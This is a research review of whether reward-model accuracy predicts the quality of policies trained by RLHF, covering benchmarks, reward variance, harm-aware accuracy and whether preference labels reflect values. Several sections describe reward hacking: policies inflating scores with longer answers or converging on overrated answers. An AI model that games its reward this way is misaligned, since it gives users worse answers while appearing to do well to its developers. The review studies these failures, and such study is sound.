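Each of the 2,830 questions in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) belongs to one user and comes with a rubric of about five points that this user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid it. The reward model is counted as right if it scores the first answer higher, but by default it receives neither the rubric nor any information about the user.

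Gemini-3-Flash also had the highest accuracy, with 72.36% on arts and entertainment, 75.94% on lifestyle and 75.51% on society and culture. It didn't know who the user was, so these figures measure how often the answer that suited the user also looked better in general, not how well the model can personalise. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this overlap, but they also describe the paired answers as differing only in how well they fit the user. The answers seem to differ in helpfulness too. In the society and culture category, human raters gave the chosen answers an average of 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30.

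A simple classifier that used only features of style, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, also told the two kinds of answer apart with 61% to 65% accuracy. Style doesn't seem to explain the reward models' results, because rewording every answer changed the models' accuracy by at most 2.1 points.

When Gemini-3-Flash received the user's profile and rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.78% and 99.09%. That is a ceiling for this benchmark, but an easy one to reach, because the same model had written the answers to fit or avoid the same rubric. Real users don't supply a rubric, so the model has to infer one from information about them. Adding a user's past questions to the input made general reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to predict a rubric from those questions recovered the loss and often made accuracy slightly higher than it was without a profile.

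*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests personalisation with users' own labels. Its 87 participants compared a chatbot's answer that drew on stored facts about them with one that didn't. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised answer 38.7% of the time and the other 41.9% of the time. To predict these choices, the team had a language model compare the answers on 12 features, such as whether the remembered facts were relevant, and then learned one set of weights for everybody. Personal information therefore affects the feature scores but not the weights, the reverse of the Swiss study's design.

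For people who weren't in the training data, the method got 72.8% of pairs right, compared with 59.6% for a prompted AI judge and an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. These figures cover only the 291 pairs where the user had called one answer "much better". Users repeated such choices 73.9% of the time, and this inconsistency limits accuracy to somewhere between about 74% and 85%, so the method may already be close to the limit.

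## Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

A more accurate reward model is usually better at picking the best of several answers, but it doesn't reliably train a better policy. Training changes which answers the policy gives, so the reward model scores answers unlike those it was tested on. How fast a policy learns also depends on how far apart the scores are, which accuracy doesn't measure.

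### Why a good test result may not carry over

Suppose a policy can give 100 answers to a prompt. A reward model ranks 99 of them correctly but gives its highest score to the worst one. The model is wrong only on the 99 pairs that include the worst answer, out of 4,950 possible pairs, so its accuracy is 98%. A policy that learned to maximise the score would give the worst answer every time.

The damage grows as the system searches harder for a high score. If the policy starts out giving each answer equally often, it gives the worst one 1% of the time. If a developer samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, they end up with the worst answer about 15% of the time. With 100 samples, that rises to about 63%.

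*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes reward hacking, in which the policy moves towards answers that aren't as good as their reward model scores suggest. Training can make the policy favour answers that were rare or absent in the preference data, so a reward model's accuracy on that data doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will behave well. Testing on more held-out pairs from the same source wouldn't help much, because those answers would be rare or absent there too.

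Developers often limit the problem by penalising the policy for moving too far from where it started. Training then maximises

average reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy),

where the KL divergence measures how much the policy's probabilities have changed. A large λ keeps the policy close to its original answers, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a case of reward hacking in which a language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, which also produced the best style-adjusted results on ArenaHard, a test of answers to difficult requests. RewardBench scores tracked reward model quality overall, but a higher score didn't necessarily lead to a better ArenaHard result.

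Even reward models with almost the same accuracy can produce opposite results. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two that write out their reasoning before picking an answer. Qwen3-14B scored 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% on RewardBench 2 and 65.2% on a set of human preferences, and RRM-32B scored 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1%. They used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

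The team attributes this to RRM-32B often picking the right answer for the wrong reason. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The better answer is sympathetic and happens to contain a bulleted list, and a reward model prefers it because of the list. The model ranks the pair correctly, but a policy trained on such rankings could learn to add lists rather than sympathy.

To measure this, Gemini-3-Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and checked whether the reward model's reasoning matched it. On HelpSteer3, the reasoning failed to match in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Two models are too few to establish the cause, and a written explanation may not reflect what produced the verdict. But the team also trained new 14-billion-parameter reward models. Rewarding them for correct verdicts alone gave 75.5% accuracy on HelpSteer3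 and a mismatch rate of 46.9%. Rewarding a correct verdict only if the reasoning also matched gave 76.3% accuracy and a mismatch rate of 29.2%. Lai and colleagues report that this second method also produced better policies.

### The first results, from 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset, with a different share of the labels flipped in each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

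(true reward after optimising the substitute − starting reward) / (true reward after optimising the true reward − starting reward).

If a policy starts at 2, could reach 6 and gets to 5, it has achieved 75% of the possible gain and missed the rest by optimising the wrong objective.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 when the policy trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper's abstract calls the relationship weak, which seems too harsh for these figures. Its stronger point is that reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Flipping labels at random is also a simple kind of error. Real reward models make systematic errors, such as favouring long answers, which may be easier for a policy to exploit.

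The choice of test pairs also affected how well accuracy predicted the policy's performance. Pairs of a very good answer and a middling one worked best for PPO, while pairs of a middling answer and a poor one worked better for picking the best of several answers. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has more need to tell good answers apart. Including more answers per prompt also improved the correlation between accuracy and policy performance, even with the same labelling budget.

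Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, report that policies trained with moderately accurate reward models performed better than those trained with the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Their accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness, depending partly on how long they had been trained.

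This is fairly weak evidence against accuracy, because other reward models scored the policies, and those models were right only 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% of the time, barely more often than the best models being tested. A policy that scored worse might therefore have been better in ways the scores didn't capture. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models lead to overfitting, but the experiment doesn't isolate overfitting as the cause.

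### Why a perfectly accurate model can be a slow teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains more clearly why an accurate reward model can train a policy poorly. The policy learns slowly if the answers it usually gives have similar scores, even when those scores are in the right order.

In a simple policy, each answer has one adjustable number, called a logit, and raising it makes the answer more likely. Without a KL penalty, training changes the logit of answer y at the rate

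π(y) × (r(y) − r̄),

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives y, r(y) is the answer's score and r̄ is the policy's average score. An answer becomes more likely if it scores above average, and the change is faster if the policy already gives it often.

Suppose answer A is better than B and B is better than C. The policy gives A and B half the time each and almost never gives C.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Accuracy | Rate of change for A |
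|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.01 | 0 | −1 | 100% | 0.0025 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.25 |

Model 2 wrongly ranks C above B, but the policy learns to prefer A 100 times faster with Model 2 than with Model 1. Rescaling wouldn't remove the difference, because both models' scores already have a range of about 1. Almost all of Model 1's range separates C from the others, and the policy rarely produces C.

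Reward variance captures this. It is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the mean score, over answers sampled from the current policy. In the example it is 0.000025 for Model 1 and 0.25 for Model 2. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises by a factor of 10. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the model is. Part of the proof shows that a policy can't start slowly and then speed up quickly, because low variance also limits how fast the rate of learning can grow.

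They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that is almost always wrong. With 100 possible answers, a reward model could score the best answer far above the rest and rank the other 99 in reverse. It would order only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly (2%), but training on it would still lead the policy to give the best answer. Training on the 98% accurate reward model from the earlier example would lead the policy to give the worst one. The proof covers simple policies with a separate logit for each answer, and it requires that the policy already give the good answer reasonably often.

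### Testing the effect of reward variance

To test the theory, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. ArmoRM, the multi-objective model with 19 ratings, supplied the true reward. Five of the reward models learned from different mixtures of on-policy pairs, whose answers Pythia had written, and off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback. For a sixth, the team shrank the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The team put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

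| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, on-policy | Accuracy, off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. A measure that averaged variance with accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

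These correlations cover only six reward models, and the one with artificially small gaps has a large effect on them. On-policy accuracy and reward variance rank the other five identically, so those five can't show which of the two matters more. The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy therefore depends on a model that ordinary training wouldn't produce. The off-policy result matters more in practice because benchmarks usually measure accuracy on other systems' answers. Among the five trained models, the one with the highest off-policy accuracy had the lowest variance and the lowest on-policy accuracy.

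Wen and colleagues had found less benefit from testing on the policy's own answers. It raised the correlation with PPO results only from 0.61 to 0.65, and it lowered the correlation with results from picking the best of several answers. The difference may come from how the two teams made their reward models. Random label noise probably lowers accuracy on all kinds of answers, while training on different answers can raise accuracy on one kind and lower it on another.

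For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect reward model raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM directly. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models, and reward hacking could make it fall. The more accurate models also typically achieved a given true reward while changing the policy less. Accuracy therefore matters more for a long training run than for a short one.

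The best reward model also depends on the policy. The team trained Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and different policies gained most from different reward models. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most in the reward it assigned, but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

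None of this applies to picking the best of several finished answers, because that depends only on which answer scores highest. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best one, however small the gaps between its scores.

### Errors that are harmless or even useful

Some reward model errors matter much more than others during training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by their effect on the true reward.

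The most surprising class of errors helps training. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 19% and bad ones 80%, its average reward is −0.638. By the formula above, training on the true reward raises the mediocre answer's logit at a rate of 0.19 × 1.438, or about 0.27, and the best answer's logit at a rate of 0.01 × 1.638, or about 0.016.

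The mediocre answer therefore gains probability much faster. As the policy starts to give it almost every time, the average reward approaches 0.8. The best answer is then only 0.2 above average and the policy rarely gives it, so the policy improves very slowly. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1. The average score starts at −0.98, so only the best answer scores above average and the policy moves straight towards it. The error lowers the reward model's accuracy if the test includes pairs of mediocre and bad answers, but it speeds up training.

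Other errors have little effect. If a bad answer scores below the policy's average, its exact score usually doesn't matter, because training is already making the policy less likely to give it. An error on an answer that the policy almost never gives is also harmless for a while. The proof of this covers only a limited period of training, and the longer that period is, the rarer the answer has to be. An overrated answer that starts out rare could still come to dominate the policy's output in a long training run.

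Harmful errors include giving a bad answer the highest score, which leads to reward hacking. A smaller error can also do harm if the policy often gives a bad answer and the reward model scores it above average but below the best answer. The policy can then get stuck on that answer, as it can on the mediocre one.

The team's proofs assume a simplified policy and a single prompt, but an experiment with real language models shows a similar effect. They asked Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, which is an equally weighted sum of two objectives. The other gave 1 only if the answer satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy could learn only that one from the weighted sum but could learn both from the all-or-nothing reward. In some other cases, the policy learned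 both constraints quickly from the weighted sum, but training with the all-or-nothing reward failed.

Both rewards in this experiment measure the constraints correctly, so per-objective accuracy can't explain the difference. A developer who combines accurate scores in a weighted sum could still get a policy that does well on the easy objective and ignores the hard one.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used their classification to change the accuracy formula. Their harm-aware accuracy forgives an error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. For N prompts,

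harm-aware accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[highest score of a rejected answer < max(score of the preferred answer, policy's average score)].

Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2, the rejected answer scores 1.5 and the policy's average score is 2.0. The pair is an error under ordinary accuracy but correct under harm-aware accuracy, because the policy is unlikely to move towards either answer. If the rejected answer scored 2.5, the pair would be an error under both measures.

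The new measure can miss serious errors. If the preferred answer is excellent, a score of 1.2 would discourage the policy from giving it, but the formula doesn't count this as an error. The measure also takes more work to compute, since the tester has to sample answers from the policy and score them. That takes little computation compared with a training run, and the tester can reuse the same samples for every reward model.

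The team trained four language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using 13 reward models for each. ArmoRM again supplied the true reward. The gain in true reward usually had a higher rank correlation with harm-aware accuracy than with ordinary accuracy. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also tended to give a gain closer to that of the best choice than choosing by ordinary accuracy did.

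Even with this improvement, accuracy was still a weak measure. No version of it reached a correlation of 0.4, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must be about 0.56 to be clearly distinguishable from zero, so these results can't show that harm-aware accuracy is useful for choosing a reward model for any one policy. The team also gave more weight to pairs whose answers the policy was likely to write, but this didn't consistently help. Results were similar with different prompts, with a different source of true rewards and with a GPT model as the judge.

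### Benchmarks and the results they predict

Accuracy seems to be a much better guide to how well a reward model picks answers from a list. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers per prompt, all from one language model, on seven tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. Average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with results on these tests. Accuracy on factual questions was the best single predictor, presumably because factual errors matter in many kinds of task.

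The correlation covers a wide range of reward models, including poor ones, so it is less useful for choosing among the best few. The seven tests, like the benchmark, mostly measure correctness, so the correlation might be weaker for qualities such as tone.

In PPO training, however, a more accurate reward model did not always produce a better policy. The team trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A standard comparison model trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model averaged 60.3. Weak reward models produced worse policies, but all the reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 brought the policy to about the level of the comparison model.

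The exceptions were reward models that didn't match the policy. Results fell sharply if the reward model came from a different branch of the Llama family than the policy, or if it was trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. The branch mattered most, and some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a good reward model to their own base model, rather than download the top model on the leaderboard.

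In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to choose measures for another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, by comparing them with the performance of trained policies. They trained language models with several reward models, then had users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, judge the language models. They report that RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these judgments among top reward models. This doesn't show that accuracy is harmful in general, because differences among top models are small and some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmark.

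The benchmark has 16,038 pairs with human preferences and 2,555 prompts with objectively checkable answers. It computes 12 measures, including accuracy, calibration and how well the reward model ranks 20 chatbots. A reward model can be poor at ordering individual answers and still rank the chatbots well, because each chatbot appears in about 1,600 pairs and many errors cancel out. LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a post about the benchmark, suggests that accuracy may be the better measure for training, where individual answers matter, and rank correlation for comparing finished chatbots.

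For the checkable questions, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt and plotted how often the reward model's top choice was correct as the number of candidates grew. A good reward model's curve keeps rising. If the curve rises from 50% with one candidate to 62% with eight, then falls to 57% with 32, the extra candidates have given the reward model more chances to pick a bad answer that it overrates. Many reward models' curves fell this way on coding problems. Reporting both the highest and final points shows how much accuracy drops after the peak, which a single accuracy figure can't show.

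They also measured accuracy on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. ArmoRM got only 61% of these right on average, ranging from 54% for coding to 71% for maths. Since the experiments on reward variance and harm-aware accuracy used ArmoRM as the true reward, they show how well policies learned to get high scores from ArmoRM, which isn't the same as giving people better answers.

The most favourable evidence on separate objectives comes from MRMBench, which measures how accurately a small classifier can judge each of six qualities from a reward model's internal representation. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, using two base models and between 50,000 and 400,000 preference pairs, and used each to train the same starting policy with PPO. For each quality, classifier accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the trained policy beat the starting policy on that quality.

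The ten reward models differed mainly in the amount of training data and the size of the base model. More data and a larger base would probably improve every classifier and every policy, so the correlation doesn't show that better information about one quality, such as harmlessness, improves the policy on that quality. Comparing each classifier with the policy's results on the other five qualities would test this. The reward models and the policy also all came from the Llama family, so they avoided the mismatch that hurt results in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

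In a second, more direct experiment, the team discarded answers during PPO if their representations were far from all the clusters for the six qualities, on the theory that the reward model's scores for such answers were unreliable. The policy's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, while discarding the same number of answers at random lowered it to 54.3%. This suggests that identifying answers a reward model can't score reliably helps train a better policy, even if the reward model's accuracy stays the same.

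### Firefighters, cars and several objectives

When a task has several objectives, developers may want a set of policies that suit different priorities. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested how well learned rewards produce such a set in two simulations. In one, 15 firefighters differ in how they weigh professionalism and proximity. In the other, 28 drivers weigh reaching a destination, safety around pedestrians and comfort. The team knew the true rewards, so it could evaluate the policies directly as well as measure the accuracy of the reward models.

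Hypervolume measures how good a set of policies is across all the objectives. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its true scores, and the hypervolume is the area or volume between these points and a fixed reference point. Suppose one policy scores 2 and 6 on two objectives, another scores 5 and 3, and the reference point is (0, 0). The rectangles between the reference point and each policy have areas of 12 and 15 and overlap by 6, so the hypervolume is 21. A policy that scores 7 and −1 adds nothing, because it is below the reference point on one objective.

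Maximum utility loss is the most that anyone could lose by using the learned set of policies instead of a reference set, whatever their priorities. For each set of weights, the tester compares the best weighted score in each set, then reports the largest difference. Suppose the reference set has one policy that scores 5 and 3 on two values and another that scores 2 and 6, but the learned set has only the first. Someone who weights the values equally loses nothing, because both policies give them 4. Someone who cares only about the second value gets 3 instead of 6, so the maximum utility loss is 3.

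The team compared three ways of learning the rewards. SVSL learns them from a fixed set of comparisons, then trains the policies. PbMORL and SVSL-P, the team's new method, also collect comparisons while the policies are training. The table gives representativeness (accuracy on the agents' overall choices) and the two policy measures, all averaged over ten runs. The team divided the car task's hypervolume by 100,000.

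| Task | Method | Representativeness | Hypervolume | Maximum utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | True rewards | | 40.52 | 0 |
| Firefighter | SVSL | 91.5% | 0 | 45.12 |
| Firefighter | PbMORL | 92.2% | 35.35 | 0.67 |
| Firefighter | SVSL-P | 96.8% | 38.98 | 0.12 |
| Car | True rewards | | 1.233 | 0 |
| Car | SVSL | 77.1% | 0.556 | 14.76 |
| Car | PbMORL | 89.0% | 1.217 | 1.10 |
| Car | SVSL-P | 90.8% | 1.197 | 1.15 |

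In the firefighter task, SVSL predicted 91.5% of the agents' choices but never produced a policy that scored above zero on both values. PbMORL was only 0.7 percentage points more accurate but achieved 87% of the reference hypervolume. A developer who compared only representativeness would have thought the two methods about equally good.

SVSL's test pairs came from the same source as its training pairs. About 80% of the trajectories followed nearly optimal policies, and the rest came from random actions. A policy in training also produces many trajectories that are neither nearly optimal nor random, and SVSL's rewards were apparently wrong for some of them. The representativeness score couldn't reflect these errors because the test contained few such trajectories.

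Collecting comparisons during training addresses this problem. At regular intervals, SVSL-P selects pairs of trajectories from the policies' recent behaviour, and a random group of agents judges which is better on each value and which they prefer overall. SVSL-P then updates the reward model and recalculates the rewards for past behaviour. If a policy finds a bad trajectory that the reward model overrates, that trajectory can appear in the next round of comparisons, and the agents' answers will lower its score.

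The two methods that collect new comparisons also get more data than SVSL, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their advantage comes from asking about the right trajectories. Giving SVSL the same number of extra comparisons from its original source would separate the two effects. The simulated agents also answer every question at no cost. SVSL-P asks each agent only about its own priorities, while PbMORL needs answers for many sets of weights. Even so, the team says real applications would need fewer questions.

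In the car task, SVSL-P was more representative than PbMORL and much more accurate about safety (88.3% coherence against 75.0%), but it had a slightly smaller hypervolume. PbMORL may have had an advantage in hypervolume because it used 28 sets of weights and SVSL-P at most 15, and adding a policy can never reduce hypervolume. The team also compared only the policies for the groups that each method finally chose. PbMORL still had the larger hypervolume (1.191 against 1.175), and SVSL-P had the lower maximum utility loss (1.52 against 1.78), but both differences are small relative to the variation between runs.

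Different reward models can also lead to the same behaviour. In some runs, SVSL-P found two groups whose weights ranked trajectories differently but produced identical policies. Putting an agent in the wrong one of those groups would count as an error under representativeness, even though the agent would get the same policy.

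## What can accuracy show about human values?

A reward model that orders 90% of held-out pairs correctly can predict a set of labels. The conclusion that it has learned what people value depends on four more claims, and accuracy is little or no evidence for most of them.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does accuracy test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts the labels | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Yes |
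| The labels record what annotators preferred | Labels from people, who give the same answers when asked again | No |
| Those preferences reflect the named objective | Pairs where length, format and other features favour the wrong answer | Only if the test has such pairs |
| The objective captures a value that people hold on reflection | People's reasons, and what they endorse after thinking about it | No |
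| The result carries over to new situations | Tests on other prompts, people and kinds of choice | Only for situations in the test |

Errors can build up between these steps. Suppose a model matches 90% of helpfulness labels, and the labels pick the truly more helpful answer on 80% of pairs. The model then picks the truly more helpful answer between 70% and 90% of the time, even though its measured accuracy is always 90%. The true figure is 90% if the model disagrees with the labels only where they are wrong, and 70% if it disagrees only where they are right.

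### Labels made by AI

Accuracy on AI-generated labels, such as GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, measures agreement with another AI model. It is useful evidence about people only if that model's labels match human judgments.

How often automatic value labels match human judgment seems to depend on how researchers check. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) uses a dataset of dilemmas with automatic labels for the preference that each option serves. Reviewers of 200 dilemmas confirmed over 98% of the labels, but they saw each label before judging it, which makes agreement easy. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), annotators saw only a short text and a list of ten values, and picked the main one. Their choice matched the AI-made label 78.1% of the time. Two annotators agreed with each other on only 62.4% of texts, so the task was hard for people too.

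*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares the original human labels with labels produced by language models and human curation. The two sets matched on 87% of uncontroversial pairs and 77% of potentially controversial ones, where people are likely to disagree. The AI-assisted labels were therefore a worse substitute for people's labels on the pairs where values are most likely to matter.

Ghafouri and colleagues warn that annotators may have no real preference to record. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out that many preference datasets contain largely nonsensical conversations, where the annotator has to pick the less absurd of two unrealistic answers. A reward model could learn to predict those choices very well, but they are poor evidence of what anyone wants from a chatbot.

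### Features that predict people's choices

A reward model can also match labels by relying on features that have little to do with the objective. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven datasets for such features without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned each answer into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its content) and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that described each difference using an average of four of 32 learned features. A language model named each feature from examples, and the team kept the names that still fit on new pairs. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

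These few features reached an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.766 for a 3-billion-parameter reward model. So a short list of features that a person can read achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The team had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, so this result applies only to more subjective requests.

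The table shows some of the larger effects. LMArena's data are votes from users who compared chatbots, and Community Alignment contains conversations that annotators started about their own values.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
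| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |

Some of these features may be part of the objective, since a list can make an answer easier to use. The effects are also correlations, so a feature may not have influenced the annotators' choices. But a reward model can learn the correlation either way.

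The sustainability result shows how misleading it can be to infer values from labels. When Movva and colleagues read the conversations, the better explanation for the labels seemed to be that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. Dislike of environmentalism seems less likely because 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model that penalised every mention of sustainability would become more accurate on this dataset, but it would score answers badly for someone who had asked how to cut their emissions.

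The datasets also contradict one another. LMArena voters mark down refusals, while HH-RLHF annotators prefer them for violent or illegal requests. Jokes make an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often train on mixtures of such datasets, and in early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reward models trained on opposing preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format.

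Movva and colleagues tested how the preference against refusals affects a reward model. A model trained on LMArena votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. They then flipped the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, and safety accuracy rose to 46.2% with no loss in overall performance. The first model did poorly on safety because it had learned the voters' choices too well. Those choices may also be poor evidence of the voters' values, because someone who votes for a toxic answer may just be testing what the chatbot will do.

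### How people and models resolve conflicts between principles

People who name the same objective may mean different things by it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho, 2026) found that people who all want AI to be truthful can have conflicting definitions of truthfulness. Even if everyone agreed on the definitions, annotators would still have to decide what to do when two objectives conflict.

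In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this freedom "alignment discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges. To measure it, they used pairs of answers from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair, they asked GPT-4o which answer better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and allowed it to choose neither. A pair counts as a consensus if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, a conflict if two principles favour different answers, and a case of indifference if no principle favours either.

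Only 15–20% of pairs were conflicts, so a reward model could resolve every conflict the opposite way from people and still be 80–85% accurate if it matched their labels on all the other pairs.

The team calls an annotator's choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus. Human annotators did this on 28.9% of consensus pairs in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. "Arbitrary" is too strong a word to cover all of these choices, because a consensus can rest on one principle out of 21, and the annotator may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. When GPT-4o acted as the annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time on both datasets, compared with 15.6% and 7.7% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o's low rate is expected, because it also supplied the labels used to test it.

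For conflicts, the team counts how often an annotator sides with each principle and fits a weight w to each one, so that

P(annotator sides with c over c′) = σ(w_c − w_c′).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with principles in place of answers. Each annotator's weights rank the principles. The discretion discrepancy between two annotators is the share of principle pairs that their rankings order differently, so it averages 50% for unrelated rankings.

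The table shows each model's discrepancy from people's overall labels. The standard errors are between about 3 and 8 points.

| Model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model for the dataset | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 8B language model, before training on reward | 69.0% | 51.3% |
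| Llama-3 8B language model, after training on reward | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |

The two reward models that the team trained on these datasets learned most of the human ranking, so a reward model can pick up people's trade-offs as well as their easy choices. But the language model trained with the Llama reward model had not moved any closer to that ranking. Buyl and colleagues suggest that training on reward may not pass people's priorities on to the policy, which would fit the other ways a good reward model can fail to produce a good policy. However, they tested the language models by asking which of two answers was better, and didn't test what the models write. On HH-RLHF, the Llama model went against a consensus about two thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing, so it may just have been bad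 at answering that question.

In the half of HH-RLHF collected to make chatbots less harmful, annotators gave the highest priority in their labels to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and the lowest to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. Because of the data's purpose, this ranking doesn't show that the annotators care little about free speech.

### Preferences and values

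*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that most preference labels are "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, in which annotators apply a standard that someone gave them, such as how well an answer follows an instruction. These judgements can differ from what the annotators would want as users and from what would be good for them overall.

A deeper objection is that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. Suppose two people choose a train over a plane, one to reduce emissions and the other out of a fear of flying. Their choices look identical in a dataset. If an airline introduces an electric plane, the first person may switch and the second won't, but nothing in the original labels would help a model predict this. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) also argues that an ordering of options doesn't record why someone holds it. Per-objective labels help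 somewhat because they record which option is better on emissions, but they don't record why a person gives emissions the weight they do.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly by interacting with AI systems, so labels collected at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. If a chatbot's users come to like its style, for example, a reward model that favours that style will become more accurate on their new labels without any change to the model.

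These are good reasons not to equate preferences with values, but weaker reasons to stop using preferences as evidence. Predicted choices can be checked against actual ones, while claims about what someone would value on reflection are hard to test. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward is reasonable in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people are usually willing to trade one thing off against another. For general-purpose assistants, they want developers to aim at standards that people have agreed on for the role, such as what makes a good assistant. They would still use people's comparisons as data, but as evidence of those standards.

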